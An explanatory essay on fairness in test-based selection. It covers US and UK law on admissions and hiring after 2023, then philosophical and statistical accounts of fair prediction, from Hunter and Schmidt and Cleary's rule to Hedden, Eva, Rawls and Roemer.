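Title VII has not changed. Rejected applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under it and under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. An employer with unequal selection rates now has less to fear from the federal government but would be unwise to discard its validity studies.

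### American admissions after 2023

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in admissions. The ruling did not depend on how well test scores predict grades. A college may neither add points to Black applicants' scores to equalize selection rates nor subtract points to correct the overprediction found in SAT data.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that colleges may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected his or her life, provided they judge the applicant as an individual. But they may not use essays to recreate the system the Court had struck down. The decision did not prohibit preferences for poor applicants. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, cited evidence that Harvard could nearly preserve its racial mix if it gave disadvantaged applicants half the advantage it gave recruited athletes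 and ended preferences for the children of alumni, donors and faculty.

This raises the question of whether a college may favor certain schools or neighborhoods partly because of the racial mix it expects. The best-known case concerns Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020 the school board dropped the admissions test, reserved places for top students from each local middle school and gave applicants credit for disadvantages such as poverty. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%.

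A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023. It noted that Asian American students made up 49% of the applicants and received 54% of the offers, so their selection rate was over a fifth higher than everyone else's. Their parents instead compared the result with earlier years. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Alito objected that, under the appeals court's reasoning, a school could deliberately discriminate against a successful group as long as that group still did better than others. This is a strong objection to relying only on selection rates, since a group's rate may be high because its applicants are well prepared. But it does not show that the school board intended to discriminate, which was also in dispute.

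The Office of Legal Counsel cites Alito's dissent and treats even neutral rules as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, if two colleges gave the same bonus to applicants from the same neighborhoods, one to recognize achievement in difficult circumstances and the other to admit more Black students, only the second would break the law. The uncertainty also affects the supply of data. The College Board cited changing government policy when it withdrew Landscape.

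A college can defend a bonus more easily if it has evidence that the bonus improves its forecasts. But the studies of Dartmouth and the Ivy-Plus colleges found that disadvantaged students did no better than their scores predicted, so colleges like these would need another reason for a bonus, such as social mobility.

Colleges face less legal pressure than employers to equalize selection rates. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals have been unable to sue under the main civil rights law on federally funded education merely because a policy has a disparate impact, but until recently they could still complain to the Education Department. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department will now treat such policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

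### Contextual offers and positive action in Britain

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, lists nine *protected characteristics*, including race, sex, disability, age and religion. Social class, family income and type of school are not on the list. A university that asks for lower grades from an applicant from a poor family is therefore not directly discriminating against a richer one under the Act. It can do this to predict results more accurately, to widen access, or both.

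A contextual offer could still discriminate indirectly if, for example, it put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. The university would then have to show that the policy was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Accurate measures of disadvantage should make this easier. A university that relied only on POLAR, which misses most students who have received free school meals, would have a weaker case than one that used free school meal status directly.

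The same rule on indirect discrimination applies to selection tests. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass for promotion. Minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates. The Court held that the candidates did not have to explain why the test put their group at a disadvantage, but that the employer could still try to justify the test. British law has no four-fifths threshold. As in *Griggs*, unequal pass rates raise the question of whether a test is justified, but do not alone make it unlawful.

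Lowering requirements for an ethnic group is legally much riskier than lowering them for poor applicants. Unequal treatment because of race is normally direct discrimination, which an employer or university cannot justify by showing that it improves prediction. Section 158 of the Act permits *positive action* if an institution reasonably thinks that a group is disadvantaged or under-represented, but the action must be proportionate. Outreach and extra tutoring meet this condition more easily than a lower grade requirement does. The Act does, however, allow institutions to treat disabled people more favorably than others.

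In recruitment and promotion, section 159 allows an employer to prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if that candidate is as qualified as the other candidate. The employer must decide case by case and may not have a general policy of favoring the group. How much this can change selection rates depends on how broadly employers may define "as qualified". In Case B, preferring minority applicants within a score band nearly tripled their selection rate.

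An employment tribunal rejected a similarly broad approach in 2019. Cheshire Police had treated 127 candidates who passed its assessment as equally qualified, although their results differed, and then favored candidates from under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force had turned down, won a discrimination claim. The tribunal did not accept that so many candidates could be equally qualified.

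## What moral views stand behind the definitions?

A law can stop an employer from using race in its forecasts, but it does not settle whether using race would be morally wrong. Hutchinson and Mitchell credit the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt with connecting test fairness to ethical theory. In 1976 Hunter and Schmidt described three positions that differ on what an institution owes to individuals and to groups.

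### Individualism and quotas

An *unqualified individualist* wants the institution to use everything that helps forecast an applicant's performance, including race or sex, and to select the people with the highest forecasts. A *qualified individualist* also selects on forecasts but refuses to use race, sex or religion, even when they would improve the forecast. A supporter of *quotas* thinks each group is entitled to a share of the places, and fills each share with the best applicants from that group.

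The two kinds of individualist agree when the groups share a prediction line. In Cole's Case B, knowing a person's group doesn't improve the prediction made from the score, so both would use a common cutoff. They disagree about Case A, where the minority scores one standard deviation lower but performs as well as the majority. An unqualified individualist uses a separate line for each group and selects 20% of each, and those selected have an average criterion result of 0.70. A qualified individualist predicts from the score alone and applies the common cutoff of 0.71. This selects about 4% of the minority and 24% of the majority, with an average result of 0.67.

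Some applicants lose a lot even though the institution loses little. A minority applicant who scores 0.70 is rejected despite an 84% chance of success, while a majority applicant who scores 0.71 gets a place with a 66% chance.

The unqualified view helps the minority in Case A, which many people will find attractive, but it can also work against a minority. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, minority students who scored 1500 on the SAT could expect about the same grades as otherwise similar students who scored 1400. An unqualified individualist would therefore mark minority applicants down by about 100 points. Someone who supports separate lines in Case A only because they improve forecasts has no basis for objecting to this.

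Qualified individualism avoids this result, and American employment law has been close to it since 1991. Its main difficulty is *proxies*, facts that carry information about group membership. If every minority applicant in Case A lived in one district, including the district in the equation would bring back the separate lines. A qualified individualist could ban every predictor that correlates with group membership, but that would also rule out the test, whose scores correlate with it at 0.37.

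Cleary's rule, applied with a separate regression line for each group, is the statistical form of unqualified individualism. Quotas in proportion to applicants give equal selection rates. Thorndike's and Cole's rules are closer to quotas than to individualism, because both can require an institution to pass over an applicant with higher predicted performance so that each group's totals satisfy the rule. However, Cole defended the equal opportunity rule by appealing to what individual applicants can claim, so the line between the positions is less sharp than the labels suggest.

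### Putting a value on each outcome

Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick concluded in 1976 that group parity rules were not viable and could even permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to maximize *expected utility* instead. An institution would state how much it values each possible outcome for each group, then choose the applicants with the highest probability-weighted average value. Novick and Petersen thought there was "high social utility in equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage", so the stated values could openly favor disadvantaged applicants.

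Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, works out the mathematics for institutions with and without a fixed number of places. In a simple version, all successes in a group count the same, all failures count the same, and rejecting an applicant counts as zero:

expected utility = chance of success × value of a success − chance of failure × cost of a failure

Suppose the university with 120 places assigns a value of 10 to a degree earned by a group A student and −10 to any failure. A high scorer from group A has an 80% chance of earning a degree, so admitting that applicant has an expected value of 8 − 2 = 6. A middle scorer from group B has a 50% chance. If the university values degrees equally for both groups, admitting that applicant has an expected value of 5 − 5 = 0.

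Equal selection rates require the university to admit 20 of these middle scorers in place of 20 high scorers from group A. The exchange is worthwhile only if a degree earned by a group B student is worth at least 22, because 0.5 × 22 − 5 = 6. If a failure counts as no loss, 16 is enough. If each failure counts as a loss of 20, because students who drop out are left with debts, the degree must be worth at least 28.

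The table applies the same calculation to the statistical rules in Case B. It shows how much a minority success would have to be worth, if a majority success is worth 1, for the institution to be indifferent between the last minority applicant and the last majority applicant it admits.

| What must be equal | Value if failure costs nothing | Value if failure costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate among the selected | 0.95 | 0.89 |
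| Prediction (Cleary) | 1 | 1 |
| Selection rate ÷ base rate (Thorndike) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Selection rate among the capable (Cole) | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Selection rate | 1.5 | 2.0 |

In Case A, all these rules imply a value of 1. So the values implicit in a rule change with the data, as Su argued. Petersen and Novick's approach instead keeps the values fixed and lets the selection rates vary.

One objection is that this only turns the dispute into one about which numbers to use. People who disagree about whether to equalize selection rates will also disagree about whether a degree should count as 10 or 22, and an institution can pick the number that produces the result it wanted. Someone must also decide whose values count, because when a student fails, the university loses little but the student may lose a great deal.

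The objection is correct but does not defeat the proposal, because every alternative also contains values. As Linn wrote in 1976, "Values are implicit in the models." Someone who has to defend the number 22 must at least explain why they did not choose 15, and must use 22 again next year.

A deeper objection is that some moral claims cannot be added up or traded off. If a capable applicant has a right to the same chance as other capable applicants, as Cole thought, no gain to the institution, however large, cancels that right. A qualified individualist would likewise refuse to let the value of a student's success depend at all on race. Expected utility is a method for people who already accept such trade-offs as legitimate.

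### Measurements and contests

The statistician Howard Wainer distinguishes between tests as measurements, which are meant to come as close as possible to the truth about a person, and tests as contests, which are meant to pick winners by rules that everyone knew beforehand. Paul Holland, another statistician, had used the same contrast in the title of a 1994 comment.

Kelley's formula shows how a measurement differs from a contest. In the earlier example, two applicants both scored 600, but the formula estimated their abilities at 580 and 560 because their groups had different averages. Someone who wants a measurement should report those estimates, but in a contest the two applicants have tied. If the second applicant had scored 610, they would have won the contest, even though their estimated ability would be 568, still below the first applicant's 580.

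The rules of a contest may exclude information, even if it improves prediction, because the contestants could do nothing about it. A runner who crosses the line first wins the race, even if the runner-up has been faster all season. If officials adjusted the times for past form, they might identify the fastest runner more accurately, but the runner who finished first would lose because of earlier races. Adjusting for how other runners from the same country usually perform would be worse still. Applicants who prepare for an exam can make a similar complaint if an institution discounts their scores because of their group.

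Dorans, Syp and Walker examine testing practice from this contestant's perspective in *Aligning Fairness Assessment With Ensuring Fair Contests for Motivated Test Takers*. The perspective fits qualified individualism well and gives a reason to care about measurement invariance. If equally able people do not have the same chance of a given score, the contest is unfair, even if the scores predict equally well.

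But a selection test is rarely only a contest. A medical student's future patients have an interest in who gets the place, and they gain nothing from a rule that ignores useful evidence. Calling selection a contest also doesn't settle what the rules should be. Golf has handicaps, and a university that announces its contextual offers in advance is running a contest with a handicap. Deciding whether that handicap is fair requires a view about which advantages should count.

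### Hedden's coins

More recently, philosophers have asked whether fairness requires any statistical rule. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a prediction method that everyone would agree is fair and checks which rules it breaks, because a rule that a perfectly fair method can break is not necessary for fairness.

In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The method predicts heads if the labeled chance is above 50%, regardless of room, and no other method could predict better.

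Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly their labeled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. In the table, heads represents success, and a prediction of heads represents selection.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
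| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Selection rate ÷ base rate | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Selection rate among the capable | 90% | 60% |
| Selection rate among those who would fail | 30% | 40% |
| Success rate among the selected | 75% | 60% |
| Success rate among the rejected | 12.5% | 40% |

Even though the base rates are equal, the method violates equal selection rates, equal error rates, and the rules of Thorndike, Cole and Linn. It satisfies only equal prediction, because a label of 0.6 means a 60% chance in either room. The other rules fail because they depend on how far people's chances are from the cutoff. Most people in room A have coins with fairly predictable outcomes, while everyone in room B has a coin close to 50%, so the method makes more mistakes in room B.

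Hedden anticipates the objection that nothing is at stake in guessing coin flips, and replies that attaching prizes to the predictions wouldn't make them unfair. The case also doesn't have to be realistic, because one counterexample is enough to show that a rule is not necessary for fairness in general.

The reply *People are not coins*, which its authors summarize for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts this conclusion but denies that it applies to most automated decisions. In the coin example, each person's label describes their own coin, whereas a university has to judge an applicant by what happened to other people with similar records. On this view, predicting someone's results from other people's is a different kind of act and might have to meet further conditions.

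Hedden partly answers this by replacing the coins with any behavior and any forecasts that state each person's true chance. But such forecasts, like the coin predictions, are the best possible, whereas an institution can usually find a better test. In Cole's Case C, the two groups have the same base rate, but Cleary's rule excludes almost the whole minority because the test predicts poorly for it. The institution chose that test, whereas nobody chose the coins in room B to be hard to predict. Hedden's argument shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but an institution that could have reduced them may still be at fault.

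### Long and Hellman on unequal errors

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against requiring equal *false positive rates*, which means that people who lack a predicted property are equally likely in every group to be wrongly flagged as having it. In Long's example, the organizer of a caving trip must exclude anyone over six feet tall but knows only the length of each person's stride. Men and women with a stride of 160 are equally likely to be too tall. If the organizer excludes everyone with a stride of at least 160, he or she might wrongly exclude 20% of the women who would have fit (20 of 100) and 50% of the men who would have fit (40 of 80).

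The men's rate is higher because more men have long strides and fewer men are under six feet. A man with a stride of 150 runs no greater risk than a woman with the same stride. To equalize the rates, the organizer would have to exclude some women while accepting men who are just as likely to be too tall.

Long holds that a fair procedure uses its cutoff to weigh the interests of everyone who might suffer from a wrong decision. An organizer who thinks getting stuck in a cave is much worse than missing a trip should set a low cutoff. Once the cutoff is right, Long regards equal prediction as necessary for a fair procedure and equal false positive rates as irrelevant.

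A second example uses COMPAS, the reoffending score. Its false positive rates were 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, so equalizing them would mean detaining fewer Black defendants or more white ones. If officials instead used the same scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equalizing the rates would mean a stricter standard for Black defendants, and less money for them. A defender of equal error rates could reply that the rule was never meant to favor a particular group. But the example still counts against anyone who supports the rule as a way to protect a disadvantaged group.

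The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates a more modest role, as evidence of unfairness but not proof. According to Loi and Heitz (2022) in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, she thinks that equal prediction mainly concerns what a decision-maker should believe, while fairness also concerns what the decision-maker does. If the balance between the two kinds of error differs between groups, the decision-maker may be treating a wrong decision as more serious for one group than for the other.

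The university example shows that unequal error ratios can be weak evidence of bias. In group A, the university selects 10% of those who would fail and rejects 60% of those who would succeed, a ratio of 1 to 6. In group B, the figures are 2.9% and 75%, a ratio of about 1 to 25. Yet the university used the same cutoff and weighed the errors the same way for both groups. The coin method also has unequal ratios, 3 to 1 in room A and 1 to 1 in room B. Differences in the groups' scores are enough to produce unequal ratios, so the ratios suggest bias only after someone has allowed for those differences.

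Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* extends Hellman's approach to all the statistical rules, including equal prediction. On this account, no rule is necessary or sufficient for fairness, and whether breaking one is evidence of bias depends on what people know about the case. The rules can therefore conflict without making fairness impossible, since pieces of evidence often support different conclusions. The drawback is that the rules alone can't settle whether a test is fair. An auditor who finds unequal error rates still has to learn how the institution chose its test, what the criterion measures and why the groups' scores differ.

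### Does fairness require equal prediction?

Neither Hedden nor Long rejects equal prediction, and the usual argument for it is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. In Fleisher's example, if men with a score of 7 have a 70% chance of graduating and women with a 7 have a 60% chance, an admissions committee has a reason to prefer men to women with the same score.

Equal prediction is not sufficient for fairness, since a test that scores everyone at their group's base rate satisfies it and can still exclude one group entirely. Fleisher also notes that ordinary machine learning often achieves equal prediction without anyone aiming for it, so some researchers doubt that it is much use for detecting bias.

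Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the argument about meaning. Everyone belongs to many groups. If 100 applicants from each of two groups have the same score, and 60 from each group succeed, that score predicts equally well for both groups, but it may predict differently for other groups the same applicants belong to.

| | Well-funded school | Poorly funded school | All |
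|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 35 of 50 succeed (70%) | 25 of 50 succeed (50%) | 60% |
| Group B | 16 of 20 succeed (80%) | 44 of 80 succeed (55%) | 60% |
| Both | 51 of 70 succeed (73%) | 69 of 130 succeed (53%) | 60% |

For an applicant from group B who attended a poorly funded school, the score might mean a 60%, 53% or 55% chance, depending on which group the applicant is compared with. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem*. Hu argues that people who say the score "means the same" for groups A and B assume, without argument, that these groups determine what it means for an individual.

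Checking more groups does not remove the problem. Hu points out that for any imperfect test, one could define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong, and the test's scores would be misleading for that group. Only a perfect test predicts equally well for every group. Matsui Smola and Smola's 2026 theorem similarly implies that any finite list of fairness criteria can miss some difference between groups.

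One could sensibly reply that fairness is about race, sex and class, and not about every group a statistician can define. But equal prediction would then matter because of what these groups have suffered or how institutions treat them, rather than because of what a decision-maker can learn about one person from a score.

Loi and Heitz take roughly this approach. They define unfairness as discrimination that leaves a socially important group worse off, and argue that unequal prediction has this effect in some cases but not in others. Their example of unfairness is a recommendation system whose scores mislead one group. A comparable case in admissions would be a website that tells applicants their chances at each college but overstates them for one group, whose members would then waste their applications. In another of Loi and Heitz's cases, prediction is unequal but error rates are equal,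 and nobody is worse off because of their group.

Hedden also considers a case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B a 30% chance. Accurate forecasts then have to use the rooms, so equal prediction conflicts with ignoring group membership. Hedden would be inclined to stop ignoring group membership. This is the disagreement that Hunter and Schmidt describe, and Hedden leans toward the unqualified individualist's side.

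Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition than calibration, called "Spanning". Every accurately calibrated set of forecasts satisfies it, and it can hold together with equal error rates outside trivial cases. This avoids the mathematical conflict, but a weaker condition also rules out fewer unfair tests. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* raises in its subtitle the question of whether conclusions about algorithms should change people's views of fairness elsewhere. If unequal error rates do not make a formula unfair, it is hard to see why they should make an interviewer unfair.

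### Eva's base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a different condition in 2022. *Base rate tracking* requires that differences between groups' average scores match the differences between their base rates:

gap in average forecasts = gap in base rates

Suppose a test gives everyone in group A a score of 80 and everyone in group B a score of 20, while the base rates of success are 50% and 32%. The test satisfies equal prediction if that means only that people with the same score have the same chance of success, because no one in group A has the same score as anyone in group B. It fails Eva's condition because the scores differ by 60 points and the base rates by only 18.

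Eva's condition resembles Thorndike's constant ratio rule, since both allow the groups to differ only as much as their success rates do. But Thorndike's rule uses the ratio of selection rates, while Eva's condition uses the difference between average forecasts. At the university, the average forecasts are 50% and 32%, the same as the groups' success rates, so the test satisfies Eva's condition. The university's decisions still break Thorndike's rule, because the number of people selected is half the number who would succeed in group A, but less than a third in group B.

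The coin method in Hedden's example breaks Thorndike's rule but satisfies Eva's condition, base rate tracking, because the average label is 0.5 in both rooms. Any forecasts that are accurate within each group also satisfy it, because their average is the base rate. Hedden's example therefore gives no reason to reject Eva's condition.

However, bad forecasts can easily satisfy the condition. A university could shuffle the forecasts at random within each group without changing the group averages. Using the condition also means accepting the base rates as the right standard. If group B's base rate is low because its schools are poor, a test that tracks the difference perfectly will pass the disadvantage on to the next stage.

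### Theories that judge the base rates

Hedden accepts that fair forecasts can lead to unjust results, and suggests that the remedy may be to change something other than the forecasts, such as taxes or criminal justice, or to use separate cutoffs. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in a textbook on fair machine learning, likewise separates the question of why one might object to a difference between groups from the question of how to measure it.

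Camilli reports that the National Academies committee on the General Aptitude Test Battery distinguished three ideas of equal opportunity. Under the narrowest, applicants compete without irrelevant barriers. A broader one gives people with similar talents similar chances in life. The most radical would give all children the same material and cultural advantages while their talents develop.

John Rawls defended the broader idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under *fair equality of opportunity*, people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. This can support much larger adjustments than prediction does. In the earlier model, disadvantaged applicants had a 50-point gap in ability and a 30-point handicap on the test, and accurate prediction required a bonus of 17.5 points if the handicap disappeared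 after admission. Someone who wants equal scores for equal present ability would add 30 points. If poor schooling and family circumstances account for the whole 50-point gap in ability, equal prospects for equal native talent would require adding 80 points.

With 80 points added, disadvantaged students would arrive about 50 points less able than others with the same adjusted score. The university would have to teach them what their schools did not, or accept that more of them will fail. Rawls's principle applies to society's main institutions, so the more natural remedy is better schools. It is hard to say what one university should do while schools remain unequal. Nobody can observe native talent at 18, and Rawls conceded that families will always affect how far children develop their talent.

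The economist John Roemer offered a more exact version in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). Roemer separates people's *circumstances*, for which they are not responsible, from their *effort*. He groups people with the same circumstances into types and ranks each person's effort within their type. In his view, people at the same percentile of effort within their types should do equally well.

In admissions, this means ranking applicants within their own type, which produces equal selection rates between types. If the two groups in Case B were types, a minority applicant with a score of 0.5 would be at the 93rd percentile within that group, and a majority applicant would need 1.5 to match. The US Employment Service calculated percentiles the same way for its referrals, using racial groups instead of Roemer's types.

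The answer depends heavily on how society defines the types. A university that considers only family income will treat a poor child at an excellent school as more disadvantaged than a slightly richer child at a bad one. If it keeps adding circumstances, each type shrinks until it has hardly anyone left to compare. Roemer also accepted that other people's interests limit the principle. Patients need competent surgeons, for example, so surgeons shouldn't be chosen just because they tried harder than others with the same childhood.

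*Luck egalitarians* hold that inequalities are unfair when they result from unchosen luck, and can be fair when they result from choice. They have the same reasons as Roemer to correct for family and schooling. But native talent is also unchosen luck, so it is unclear why a talented applicant should get a place ahead of an untalented one who worked as hard. Most luck egalitarians would answer that institutions also have to produce good doctors and engineers, which brings back the trade-off between fairness and predicted performance.

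This view also requires separating luck from choice, which is hard. A 16-year-old who stops studying has made a choice, but perhaps one that nobody at home discouraged. A university that tries to tell the two apart has to ask applicants to describe their misfortunes, and the philosopher Jonathan Wolff has objected that such inquiries can be humiliating. Using data on free school meals and on applicants' schools is less intrusive, but the university learns less about the individual.

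Under a theory of *desert*, the place should go to whoever has earned it. If people earn it by what they have achieved, the highest scorers deserve it. If they earn it by effort, a student who scores 1400 at a poor school may deserve it more than one with the same score at a rich school, even if both will get the same grades. Dartmouth admitted less advantaged applicants with such scores at about twice the rate of others, and one possible reason is admiration for what they had overcome.

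Desert depends on what people have already done, so it conflicts with most of the statistical rules. An applicant has not yet earned a degree, and the forecast that he or she will earn one is based largely on other people's results, so it is strange to say that someone deserves a place because of a 70% chance of success. But universities cannot observe effort directly, and Rawls doubted that people deserve credit even for effort, because the willingness to try depends so much on a fortunate upbringing. Desert also provides little justification for turning down a well-off applicant who worked just as hard but lost the place to someone with a contextual offer. The only justification is that the well-off applicant's results took less effort, which the university usually cannot check.
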